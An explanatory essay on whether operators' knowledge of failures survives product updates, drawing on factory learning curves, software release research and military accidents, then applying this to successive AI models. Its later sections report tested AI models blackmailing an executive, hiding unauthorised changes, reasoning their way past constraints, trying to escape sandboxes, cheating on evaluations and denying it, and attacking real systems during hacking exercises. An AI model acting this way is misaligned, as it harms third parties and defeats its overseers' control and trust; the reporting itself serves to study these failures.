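The decision can change if the expert looks further ahead. If she accepted 0.66 on the first case in this example and then kept switching, she would get 0.73 on the second, compared with 0.68 if she had stayed. Refusing to switch makes sense only if she cares mostly about the immediate result, as she might if a single mistake could injure a patient.

The example also depends on low carry-over. For an expert to refuse a switch that a novice makes, a times the improvement factor must be below 1, and here it is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If a were 1, as in the earlier table, the expert would gain more from switching than the novice, because she would bring more usable knowledge to a better tool. So experienced operators' reluctance is a poor sign of whether an update is good. They may be right that they would lose a lot of knowledge, or they may underestimate how much of it would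 still apply.

### Forgetting and new models at an aircraft factory

The sizes of a and s have to be measured. Manufacturers have kept useful records because they often change products while keeping the same factory, and they count the hours of work that go into each unit.

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the company's labour records for 238 of them. The labour needed to build each aircraft had fallen to about a sixth of the first one's by the 112th, in the fifth year of production, but then it rose. An ordinary learning curve can't explain the rise, because it measures experience as the total number of aircraft built so far, which never falls.

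Benkard therefore let experience fade and let it depend on the model of aircraft. Organisational forgetting is the loss of an organisation's production experience over time. Each month the company keeps a share δ of its experience and adds the aircraft it has just built. An aircraft of the same model adds 1, and one of the other model adds only λ:

experience now = δ × (experience last month) + (same model built) + λ × (other model built)

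The estimate for δ was 0.96, so 61% of the company's experience survived a year (0.96¹² = 0.61). The company could lose the other 39% without each mechanic forgetting that much of the job. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and when it laid people off, it often couldn't get the same workers back. Its union agreement also let employees change jobs by seniority, and a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them.

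Benkard estimated λ at 0.70 and interprets this as about 70% of production tasks overlapping between the original L-1011 and the L-1011-500, a later model with a shorter fuselage. The margin of error is fairly wide, roughly 0.56 to 0.84. In Benkard's equation, the labour for an aircraft is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.63. The first -500 therefore needed about 25% more labour than another aircraft of the original model would have (0.70^−0.63 = 1.25). Building both models in equal numbers would have kept labour about 11% higher on each. These increases are large, given that both models were built on the same production line in the same plants.

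A simpler explanation for the rise in labour is that making two models at once is inefficient. An ordinary learning curve with a fixed penalty for joint production fitted the data almost as closely overall. Benkard prefers forgetting and partial carry-over because the labour needed for the -500 kept rising for about two years after its introduction, although the number of models had stopped changing. The labour needed for the two models also converged over time, as it should if workers gradually learned the new one. This makes partial carry-over a reasonable explanation, but the exact figure of 70% depends on the form of the equation.

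For operators of AI systems, forgetting at Lockheed's rate would matter less than frequent new versions. A team that lost 4% of its experience a month would lose about 8% during the 60 days that an average Opus model stayed the newest. If each update made 30% of the team's remaining knowledge useless, and the team learned nothing new, six updates would leave 12% of the original knowledge (0.7⁶ = 0.12). If every update affected the same 30% of the work, 70% of the knowledge would survive all six. Operators would therefore gain a lot from finding out which parts of their work updates rarely change.

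### Carry-over between generations of memory chips

Chip makers have had to replace entire product generations faster than aircraft makers, who bring out new models every few years at most. Early in a memory chip's production, up to 90% of a factory's output can be faulty, but with experience the share can fall below 10%. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied 32 producers of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers, from 1974 to 1992. They estimated that a firm's costs fell by about 20% each time its experience with a chip doubled.

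Irwin and Klenow then tested whether experience with one generation lowered costs in the next. The effect was statistically significant in five of seven comparisons, but it was large in only two and too small to matter in the other three. Making one chip of the previous generation counted as much as making 0.36 of a new one when firms moved from 4K to 16K chips, and 0.13 when they moved from 256K to 1M chips. In their summary, Irwin and Klenow call even these two effects only marginally significant. They found practically no carry-over for the two newest generations.

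Consistent with this result, seven companies entered the market for 64K chips while five left, and the newcomers succeeded without experience of the earlier generation. However, the estimated carry-over for 64K chips was large (0.31) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so experienced firms may have had some advantage. Irwin and Klenow also had no direct data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using assumptions about how the firms competed.

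In all seven comparisons, a firm learned more from each new-generation chip made by another firm than from each previous-generation chip it had made itself, though the difference was negligible for 64K chips. The knowledge may have spread through engineers changing jobs, joint ventures or informal contacts, but the study can't distinguish between these. If AI systems are similar, an operator of a new version may learn more from others who already use it than from her own experience with the old one.

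*Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found, by contrast, that learning across generations was "pervasive" in EPROMs, a type of chip that keeps its data when the power is off. Gruber suggests that this gave early entrants an advantage and could explain why Intel stayed ahead for several generations. Loyal customers or better research could also keep a leading firm ahead. Because the findings for two kinds of memory chip were opposite, carry-over measured in one product is weak evidence about carry-over in another, even a closely related one.

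### Making old and new products together

*Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) uses weekly records from 2001 to 2011 from one plant that made high-technology hardware components. The plant made five generations of its main product, which accounted for 86% of its output, and kept making older generations after new ones arrived. It also made 14 other types of product.

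Productivity rose when the plant made several generations of the main product at once. Egelman and colleagues measured this overlap as one minus the sum of each generation's squared share. The measure is 0 if the plant makes only one generation and 0.5 if it makes two in equal amounts. Overlap rose from 0 to 0.75 over the decade, and they estimate that this increased output by 43% with the same labour and experience.

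Part of the gain came from knowledge transferred from older generations to newer ones, nearly all of it in a new product's first year. In that year, making one older unit appeared to add as much knowledge as making almost three new ones. That ratio is hard to believe, but the margin of error easily includes one for one. After the first year there was no clear transfer. Even after accounting for transfer, more overlap between generations was associated with higher output, so making them together may have had other benefits.

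Managers and engineers at the plant partly explained how this happened. Drawing on their experience with early generations, they had rearranged the testing equipment and procedures so that they could test several generations quickly. They had also found it more efficient to introduce changes as a block than one at a time. Similarly, if the editor meets six changes together, she has one difficult period instead of six and spends more time with a version she knows.

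Product variety did not help in general. Other types of product lowered productivity in some estimates, and special versions for individual customers clearly did. A 1% rise in special versions of the main product, relative to output, reduced production by 0.2%. Overlap between generations seems to have helped because they belonged to one family and shared methods that engineers could improve. Running an old and a new AI version side by side might help operators for a similar reason, but only if someone compares the two and changes how people work.

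This result is hard to reconcile with the DRAM study, because chip makers also produced neighbouring generations at the same time and still showed little carry-over. The difference may lie in the products or in the data each study used. Egelman and colleagues had weekly data from one plant and interviewed its staff, while Irwin and Klenow had quarterly data on whole companies. We can't tell from one successful factory what is typical, and the overlap rose while the plant was also improving in other ways.

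Egelman and colleagues also found no forgetting. Their estimate rules out a loss of more than about 14% a year, far below Lockheed's 39%. They list six earlier studies that found significant forgetting, including Benkard's, and two that found little or none. The findings probably differ partly because organisations keep their knowledge in different places. At Lockheed much of it was in the skills of workers who changed jobs or left, while at the component factory engineers had built some of it into tests that stayed in place.

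### Cheaper production and knowledge of failures

Most of these studies measure cost or output rather than knowledge of where something fails. Benkard notes that anything that goes wrong while an aircraft is being built takes extra labour to fix, so labour hours reflect the faults that Lockheed caught but not those that nobody noticed. Similarly, a team using a new AI version may work faster while accepting a new kind of error, and this would look like successful learning in a cost record.

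Measures of how much experience carries over also combine its benefits and harms. Egelman and colleagues point out that workers may apply what they learned on one product to another where it is wrong, and that the resulting loss can look like forgetting. Jovanovic and Nyarko's model excludes this harm because the person in it knows how far to trust her old knowledge. The doctor using the readmission classifier did not know this, and her experience with elderly patients made her decisions worse. A figure such as 70% could therefore be the net effect of a large body of knowledge that still works and a few dangerous outdated rules.

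Defects are closer to the failures that operators of AI systems need to know about. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) studied a major car maker's assembly plant as it introduced three variants of a car one after another. According to the summary by Egelman and colleagues, defects in the first variant became more common when the plant started up the second, but defects in the second did not increase when it started up the third. Starting up the second variant may have taken people's attention away from the first. An AI team that moves part of its work to a new version might likewise see more errors get through in the part that stays on the old one, even though the old version has not changed.

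Levitt and colleagues also found that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. This fits the plant's use of systems for measuring and improving productivity, which could preserve a lesson after the person who learned it had moved on. Such systems protect an organisation against staff turnover but not against a change in the product, since a written rule about one variant's weak point can remain in use when a new variant has a different one.

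## What software and automated vehicles show about learning across releases

Lockheed built two models of its airliner in 14 years, whereas a large bank can change its software hundreds of times a day. People who write and run software have therefore had far more practice at relearning than factory workers. Many of them also record what went wrong after a change, which makes it possible to check whether they learn from it.

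### How much change people can absorb

Meir Lehman began studying how large programs change while at IBM in the late 1960s, and later summed up the results in a set of "laws". The fifth, conservation of familiarity, concerns how much can change from one release to the next. In *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle*, Lehman (1979) reported that the growth of three systems varied widely from release to release, but that the average over many releases stayed remarkably constant. Releases that grew by more than about twice the average performed poorly, had many faults, and ran late and over budget.

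Lehman's explanation was that people have to relearn a program when it changes. After some time with a release, programmers and users can work with it almost without thinking. A new release makes the program unfamiliar again, even to the programmers who prepared it, because each of them worked on only a small part of the changes. People also have to understand each change alongside all the others, so Lehman reasoned that the effort of relearning grows at least with the square of the amount changed. He suggested that above some critical amount of change, people cannot regain their mastery just by reading the code and the manual, and have to use the complete system.

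Release size matters so much because the number of pairs of changes people have to understand grows faster than the number of changes. Ten changes make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2) and 20 make 190, so splitting 20 changes into two releases of ten leaves 90 pairs to understand instead of 190. But every release also takes some effort to install and test, whatever its size. If that effort equals the work of understanding 100 pairs, one release of 20 changes takes as much work as understanding 290 pairs, two releases of ten also take 290, and four releases of five take 440. Lehman's argument therefore favours moderate releases over the smallest possible ones, which fits the component factory whose engineers preferred to introduce changes in a block.

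The average can stay constant without anyone planning it. When a release goes smoothly, managers ask for more in the next one, until a release causes so much trouble that they have to use the following one to fix it. Lehman thought this cycle kept releases close to the most change that people could absorb.

Later research gives the law mixed support. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed four decades of attempts to test it. A 1988 thesis on the Unix operating system found that the commercial versions followed the law, while the research and academic versions grew rapidly. Of seven later studies of open-source software that reached a verdict, four rejected the law, two supported it and one partly supported it. At least two of the four rejections included the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, so their evidence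 overlaps. One of the two supporting studies relied on a qualitative review without measurements.

*The Linux kernel as a case study in software evolution* (Israeli and Feitelson, 2010) examined 810 versions released over 14 years. According to Herraiz and colleagues, it found that familiarity with the system survived from one minor release to the next, but that major releases changed too much at once to preserve it. A standard score for how easy the code is to maintain rose over the years, even though Linux grew faster during much of that time than Lehman's laws allow.

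These studies used the size and complexity of the code to measure familiarity, and did not test how well anyone understood a release. They give good reason to doubt that the average amount of change stays constant in every project. They provide much less evidence on whether people lose more of their knowledge after a big release than after a small one, which operators would want to know. Lehman acknowledged that he knew of no precise way to measure how much a release changes.

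In *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, Brush (2020) observes that engineers instinctively slow down changes after an outage, and argues that this makes further failures more likely. If the postponed changes pile up and go out together, people have to absorb them all at once.

### How many failures come from changes

Site reliability engineering is Google's name for the work of keeping large online services running. According to O'Reilly's *Introduction*, written by the Google vice-president who founded the field, changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages. Google's engineers write a postmortem for every significant incident, recording the failure, its causes and the changes made after it. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of a program triggered 37% of the outages, new configurations (the settings that tell a program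 how to run) triggered 31%, and hardware accounted for 2%.

A single change is much safer than these figures might suggest. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) studied 175,000 changes that the bank ING made to its computer systems in one year, about 480 a day. Staff linked about 2.4% of them to an incident in the two highest priority levels. The true share is probably higher, because a change counted only if someone named it in the incident record, and people under pressure to resolve an incident tend to neglect the paperwork.

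An operator needs both figures. When a service fails, she should first ask what changed, but only about 1 in 42 changes at ING caused a serious incident. Claude Code users who suspected an update made a sensible first guess, but an update alone was weak evidence that anything had gone wrong.

ING's records also helped predict which changes would fail. Kapel and colleagues trained statistical models on past changes and incidents, and the best model outperformed the rules the bank had been using to score risk. The written description of a change and information about the responsible team were among the most useful predictors. So an organisation's records can contain information about failures that its rules don't use, but someone has to analyse the records to find it.

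Configuration needs particular attention because people can change it without changing the program. Configuration errors were the most common cause of failure in Microsoft's and Google's reports on their own cloud services, according to *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025). The lower reasoning effort in Claude Code was a configuration change, and the line in its instructions that limited the length of answers was in effect one too.

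Other failures occur because only one part of a system changes. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), a summary of research by Liu and colleagues, reports that changes in data formats caused 21% of the software bugs behind severe incidents. In a typical case, programmers update one component and change the layout of its database table, while another component still relies on the old layout. Someone who tests either component alone will find nothing wrong. All but one of these bugs involved more than one process or machine. The same problem can arise when a new AI version wraps its answers in extra formatting, as GPT-4 did with its code in 2023.

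### Fixes that bring new faults

Fixes, like other changes to software, can introduce new flaws. Salon's *A unified theory of software evolution* (2002) quotes the computer scientist Fred Brooks as saying that, as a program ages, its maintainers spend less effort on the original flaws and more on those introduced by earlier fixes. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on managing software projects, Brooks, an experienced manager, estimated that a fix had a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another defect.

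Yin and colleagues measured the problem in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, a 2011 study of four large operating systems. They sampled fixes for faults that had come to light after release. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of these fixes, depending on the system, were wrong and affected users. If a share q of fixes is wrong, and each wrong fix needs another with the same chance of error, then each original fault takes on average:

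1 ÷ (1 − q)

fixes. At the measured rates, 100 faults would take between 117 and 132 fixes. An operator who reads that a provider has repaired a fault should therefore test that case again before she drops her precautions, and test the cases around it as well.

Programmers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of the wrong fixes. This alone doesn't prove that inexperience caused the mistakes, since these programmers may also have made many correct fixes. Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa offer more direct evidence in *Learning from Experience in Software Development*, a 2007 study of 14 years of work on a telephone switching product. When a developer handled a change alone, experience with the same system raised productivity the most. For groups, experience with related systems helped more. Experience with unrelated systems helped least at every level.

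People therefore learn a particular program even while they keep changing it. Part of that knowledge carries over to similar programs, much as it did between product generations in some factories. But the study, like most of the factory studies, measured productivity, so it can't show whether people got better at foreseeing failures.

### Faults that stay in the same places

The best evidence that knowledge of faults can last across releases comes from research on where faults occur. In *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems*, published in 2005, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell followed two industrial systems, one through 17 releases over four years and the other through nine releases over two. For each release, they used the code itself and each file's history of changes and faults to rank the files by how many faults they expected to find. The top 20% of files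 contained between 71% and 92% of the faults in a release, with an average of 83%.

A team with time to examine only a fifth of the files could thus find most of the faults in a version that nobody had used yet. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because files with many faults also tend to be long. If the top fifth of the files held half of the code, a team reading the same amount of code at random would find about half of the faults. Even a much simpler version of the ranking captured 73% of the faults in one system and 74% in the other.

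People can also use this knowledge to decide where to look for failures, but not to predict what they will find. A programmer may know from experience that the billing files break in almost every release without knowing how they will break next time. That is often enough for an operator, because a rule to check every invoice after an update can remain useful long after the fault that prompted it is gone.

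Repairs after incidents are similarly concentrated. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that repairs at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, clustered in a few code collections and were 4.6 times as likely as other changes to involve server configuration. This is weaker evidence about where the faults lie, because engineers may make repairs where it is easiest.

A known weak spot may go unfixed. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) examined one year of incidents in a Microsoft email service and found that incidents with the same or similar causes often recurred within a short time, partly because the first response had left the underlying cause in place. This is bad for users, but engineers who remember the last incident can recognise the next one sooner.

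### When stored knowledge goes out of date

Software teams turn past failures into checks and written instructions so that they don't rely on memory alone. According to O'Reilly's chapter, engineers at Google restored service about three times as fast when they had planned and written down a response beforehand as when they improvised. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of failure involved, since people are likely to write instructions for familiar ones.

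A growing record of past failures can also lead developers to avoid review. The same chapter describes companies in which the people who run a service insist on checking every new launch for every problem that has ever caused an outage. The list grows without limit, and some checks are much more useful than others. Developers respond by making fewer official launches and calling their changes "flag flips" or "incremental updates", which don't need a full review, so the organisation applies its record of failures to fewer and fewer changes.

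Individual checks also become outdated. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic health checks that Meta runs while it releases a change. An engineer might, for example, set a limit on the share of requests that may fail. The services change daily, with new kinds of work, dependencies and errors, while the engineer turns to other things. Over time, Meta accumulated many checks that no longer measured what the engineers had intended.

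Badly set checks also wear out the engineers who receive the alarms. Those who had seen too many false alarms stopped investigating, and some asked to delete the checks. Meta then began comparing each alarm with what had happened and showing engineers which of their checks were poor. Engineers could also test a new limit on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, before using it. Over one year, the company-wide false alarm rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and broadly confirmed the figure.

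A team could lower its rate of false alarms by loosening every limit, so the improvement doesn't by itself prove that the checks caught more real faults. KL and colleagues recognise this trade-off and measure both sides, but they publish a figure only for false alarms. Meta had to keep testing what it had written down about failures, because a check that was right when written could become wrong without anyone editing it. Most engineers never changed the standard checks that came with a new service, so Meta achieved more by improving those than by helping individuals write better ones.

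### Cars that change after purchase

Drivers have no such staff to help them. Some car makers now update vehicle software wirelessly, so a car may run a different version in the morning than it did the night before. Mohanty and colleagues describe problems that drivers reported after Tesla released a test version of its Full Self-Driving software in September 2023. One driver had to take over to avoid a crash when the car suddenly swerved towards the median of a highway at high speed. Several other drivers reported similar problems, and people were unsure what had changed.

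Such reports can't show whether the update was to blame, because nobody tested the old version on the same road under the same conditions. The cause was clearer in a recall two years earlier. In October 2021 Tesla sent an update to drivers who were testing Full Self-Driving, and some of their cars began giving false collision warnings or braking without reason. Tesla traced the fault to a communication error between two chips, withdrew the update and sent a corrected one within days. The formal recall covered 11,704 vehicles.

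The emergency braking system was meant to prevent collisions, and drivers had good reason to leave it on. After the update, it could create a danger by stopping a car in moving traffic. Experience with the old version would not have prepared drivers for that.

The manufacturer, like any provider with many customers, could encounter the fault far sooner than one driver. If 11,704 cars each run for an hour a day, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 hours will happen about 12 times on the first day, while a single driver would need about eight years to have a 95% chance of encountering it. Whether this helps the driver depends on how soon the company recognises the pattern and what it tells her.

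Research on ordinary software suggests how people may react to bad updates. In the studies that Mohanty and colleagues review, users who expected disruption put updates off, and many turned off automatic updates after a loss of performance. Notices that didn't make clear what had changed often confused owners of smart-home devices. A driver who put off updates would keep the version whose faults she knew but miss repairs, so she would be safer only if the old version's faults were less dangerous than the new version's.

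### When users' experience reaches developers too late

Frequent change can undermine what operators know, but it can also let developers act on that knowledge. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines military software whose developers heard from its users only near the end of the project, when the basic design was too expensive to change. Under this "waterfall" method, developers first fix the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system.

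In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system supplied correct data showing that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display didn't show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out during combat by comparing readings from different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

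During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because of a timing error that grew while the system's computer stayed on. Specialists had already written a correction but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long periods without restarting it. The crews did run it that way, so the specialists lacked knowledge that the crews had about how the system was used.

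In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three of the Patriot missile system's 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft, and three airmen died. Tests had shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile aimed at its radar. The developers had not corrected this, and the army had not included it in operators' training. Pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars often locked on to their planes.

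Operators' workarounds can add to the danger. Crews of American destroyers regularly disabled a touch screen in their new navigation system to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The commander of the USS John S. McCain was used to running the system in backup mode, partly because he didn't understand some of its automatic functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards and let crew members at different stations take over the steering. In August 2017 the crew lost track of which station controlled what, and the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker. Ten sailors died in the collision. The Navy surveyed its crews only afterwards, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

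Ding contrasts these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which worked in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the team made several repairs within 12 hours, guided by its users. The military directed 2,627 flights in the operation.

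The comparison is only suggestive. Ding chose three accidents and one success, and the success was a single 17-day operation in which a software failure would have been less deadly than a mistaken missile launch. Fatigue, poor training and complex systems also contributed to the accidents. But Ding shows in some detail that people had raised specific problems before lives were lost, so slow feedback is not just an explanation made in hindsight.

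Taken with Lehman's argument, these cases show that developers face a conflict. Each update makes users less familiar with the system, but without updates users have to live with faults they have already found. The Patriot crews in Dhahran would have gained far more from one more release than they would have lost by having to relearn the system. When developers update a system without listening to users, the users lose just as much familiarity and may not get the fixes they need.

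### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Ordinary software has parts that people can inspect. A programmer can list the files that differ between two releases and concentrate on those, and a change log can describe each difference. Lehman warned that a change in one place could still unexpectedly alter how code behaves elsewhere, and the data-format failures show how that happens. But a programmer can trace the connections through the code, and a file that nobody changed still contains the same instructions.

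A retrained AI model comes with no comparable list. Training can adjust all of its weights at once, and an operator can't tell by comparing the old and new weights whether the model has become worse at reading invoices. Mohanty and colleagues note that software updates often visibly change an interface or its functions, whereas a model's behaviour can change with no outward sign. The operator has to find the differences by running both versions on the same work.

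Lehman's advice to limit the size of a release needs a new measure of size for AI models, since the number of changed weights is of little use. The negative flip rate is a better candidate because it measures how much an operator would have to relearn. By that measure, an update with a small change in version number can be a large release, as the move from Llama 3 to 3.1 was in the tests of relevance grading.

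The work on fault location is harder to apply to AI models, which have no files that operators could rank by past faults. Operators can instead rank kinds of task, such as handwritten forms or long tables, but past failures on a kind of task may be a less reliable guide. The fault histories in Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell's study were informative partly because the files mostly kept their contents from one release to the next, whereas retraining may change how a model handles any kind of task.

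The software around a model has settings, code and logs like any other software, so the lessons about outages and faulty fixes apply to it directly. The bug that erased Claude's earlier reasoning was an ordinary software fault that engineers could find in the code. The line that limited the length of answers was only partly like one. Anyone at Anthropic could read the line and see when a colleague had added it, but they had to run the model with and without it to learn that it made the answers worse.

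## Which failures recur from one AI version to the next

After a failure, an operator of an AI model has only a description of what went wrong, whereas a software team can go back to the files that failed, because most of them are still there in the next release. Whether the operator's description stays true after an update depends partly on how general it is.

Suppose an agent that files expense claims meets a receipt without a tax number and invents one, because the form won't accept an empty field. The operator could record this failure at three levels:

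- As a single case: the agent gets this receipt wrong.
- As a pattern: the agent invents values for required fields that are missing from a receipt.
- As a general tendency: when the agent can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

The operator learns exactly which claim to correct from the single case, but nothing about other receipts. She learns from the pattern to compare required fields with the receipts. The tendency also applies to travel bookings, database queries and work she hasn't given the agent yet, but she can't tell from it what the agent will do there.

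Knowledge of a general tendency should last longer than knowledge of a specific pattern, because the tendency persists as long as any of its patterns does. Suppose a tendency appears in ten patterns, and each update has an independent 50% chance of removing each one. A particular pattern then has a 12.5% chance of surviving three updates. The chance that at least one of the ten survives is 99.9% after one update (1 − 0.5¹⁰) and 74% after three (1 − 0.875¹⁰). The operator would be right to stay cautious, but she wouldn't know which patterns remained.

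Almost every update fixes some individual cases and breaks others, as the flip rates showed. Finding out what happens to broader patterns and tendencies requires running the same test on successive versions.

### Patterns that shrank, persisted or came back

Blackmail nearly disappeared in later models on the test that made it famous. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) recounts a study of 16 models from several developers. The models worked as agents in fictional companies, where they read emails and faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. In one set-up, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic then changed its training, and in May 2026 it reported that several later models had never attempted blackmail in the original test. It cautioned that the models might already have been exposed to the test,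 and that the result didn't guarantee safety elsewhere.

Researchers soon found other failures. A follow-up on Anthropic's research blog describes agents that altered records, hid a change to code, mislabelled transcripts and coached a human to act for them. In one simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them, according to Exame. The researchers chose scenarios likely to produce failures, so the rates don't describe normal use. Still, when the blackmail stopped, an operator would have been wrong to conclude that agents no longer acted against instructions.

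Some failures persist from one version to the next without anyone noticing. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that required clicking and typing in ordinary programs, it found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. It then ran the same test on Opus 4.5 and got similar results, The Decoder reported. A customer who read only the new model's document could have thought the weakness was new.

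The best figures for a failure that persisted and one that returned come from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. Both failures involve what the company calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. To measure a mild form, Anthropic counted the training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. Late in training, the rate was 2.6% for Opus 4.6, 2.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.0% for Mythos 5, 2.7% for Opus 5 and 2.5% for Mythos 5.1. The training tasks differed between models, so the small differences in rate mean little, but this mild form clearly persisted.

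Severe biased reasoning fell, rose and fell again across successive Claude models. Anthropic ran each model through 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and had another model grade its reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Earlier models, from the Claude 4 family to Opus 4.8, averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, its successor Mythos 5 about 4.0, and Mythos 5.1 1.6.

Anthropic thinks a training decision contributed to the failure's return. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks with a real obstacle, where it earned a reward only by accepting that it had failed. The other went without these tasks and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the usual variation. The company now considers leaving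 out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of them averaged 2.8 on the scale. Customers couldn't have foreseen the failure's return because they couldn't know which training had been suppressing it.

### One tendency, different tests

If working around obstacles were a stable trait of each version, a version that did it often in one test should also do it often in others. Anthropic's assessment allows a check, because the company gave eight models two kinds of simulated task that they couldn't complete within the rules. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. The other was ordinary programming or data work that required the model to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. The table gives the percentage of runs with a serious violation.

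| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

All eight models broke the rules in at least one of the tests, so the tendency is widespread. But a model's results on one test do little to predict its results on the other. The rank correlation between the two tests is exactly zero, where 1 would mean the models came in the same order on both and −1 would mean the reverse order. Mythos 5.1 is the clearest example of the mismatch, since it never tried to leave the sandbox but took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking runs. Eight models are too few to establish that the true correlation is zero, and Anthropic warns against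 reading too much into the order.

In a further simulation, modelled on an attack by OpenAI's models, none of the eight models attacked. They included Mythos 5, which had taken severely harmful actions in 82% of runs of the hacking exercise. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

These rates are probably higher than operators would see. An automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, and in every run of the hacking exercise that included a severely harmful action, the model's output had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The comparison is more useful for showing how much a tendency varies than for estimating how often it causes trouble.

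Anthropic also replayed recordings of real incidents up to the point where a model had taken a harmful step, then had other models continue from there. Opus 5 held back every time in a recording of Mythos 5, but almost never in a recording of an unreleased research model, where the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Testing Opus 5 on only one of these recordings would have given an operator a confident but misleading opinion of it.

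An overall improvement can hide a worsening pattern, as it did with OpenAI's models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would attack outside parties in simulated hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, though its set of tests was smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Yet in OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. A company could reasonably have seen Astra as safer for programming, but it had a new reason for caution when using the model for security testing.

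### Failures that different models share

Switching providers doesn't necessarily get rid of a failure mode. AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each and found that all five cheated, which it defined as breaking a rule or going beyond what the task allowed to reach the goal (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). They looked up answers, got around network restrictions or attacked systems unrelated to the task, and some guessed.

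More capable models didn't cheat more often than weaker ones. AISI thinks the rate depends more on how developers train a model than on what it can do, so an operator can't predict from a successor's greater ability whether it will cheat more or less. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they identified it as wrong less than half the time. The true rates of cheating may be higher than measured, because AISI's automatic monitor could miss attempts.

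Shared weaknesses matter to operators who use one model to check another. Suppose a model errs on 10% of tasks and a checker misses 10% of those errors. Only 1% of tasks then end in an undetected error. If the checker has the same blind spot for half of the errors and misses 10% of the rest, it misses 55% in all, and undetected errors rise to 5.5% of tasks. The danger may be greatest when both models come from one family, since such models can have similar blind spots, as AISI warns in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Consistent with this, successive versions of the open Qwen models shared more errors than chance would predict.

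### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Fortune (2026) reported that the news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic found three incidents, then a fourth in August among transcripts the first search had missed.

All four happened during hacking exercises from the same outside company, in which Claude had to find hidden information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic's assessment describes what each model did and how it explained the systems it attacked.

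| Model | What it did | How it explained the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into another party's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied users' data and deleted an account | A real company, but one it was allowed to attack |
| Unreleased research model | Entered one outside system and stopped after realising that it was real | A copy of the whole internet |
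| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | A simulation |

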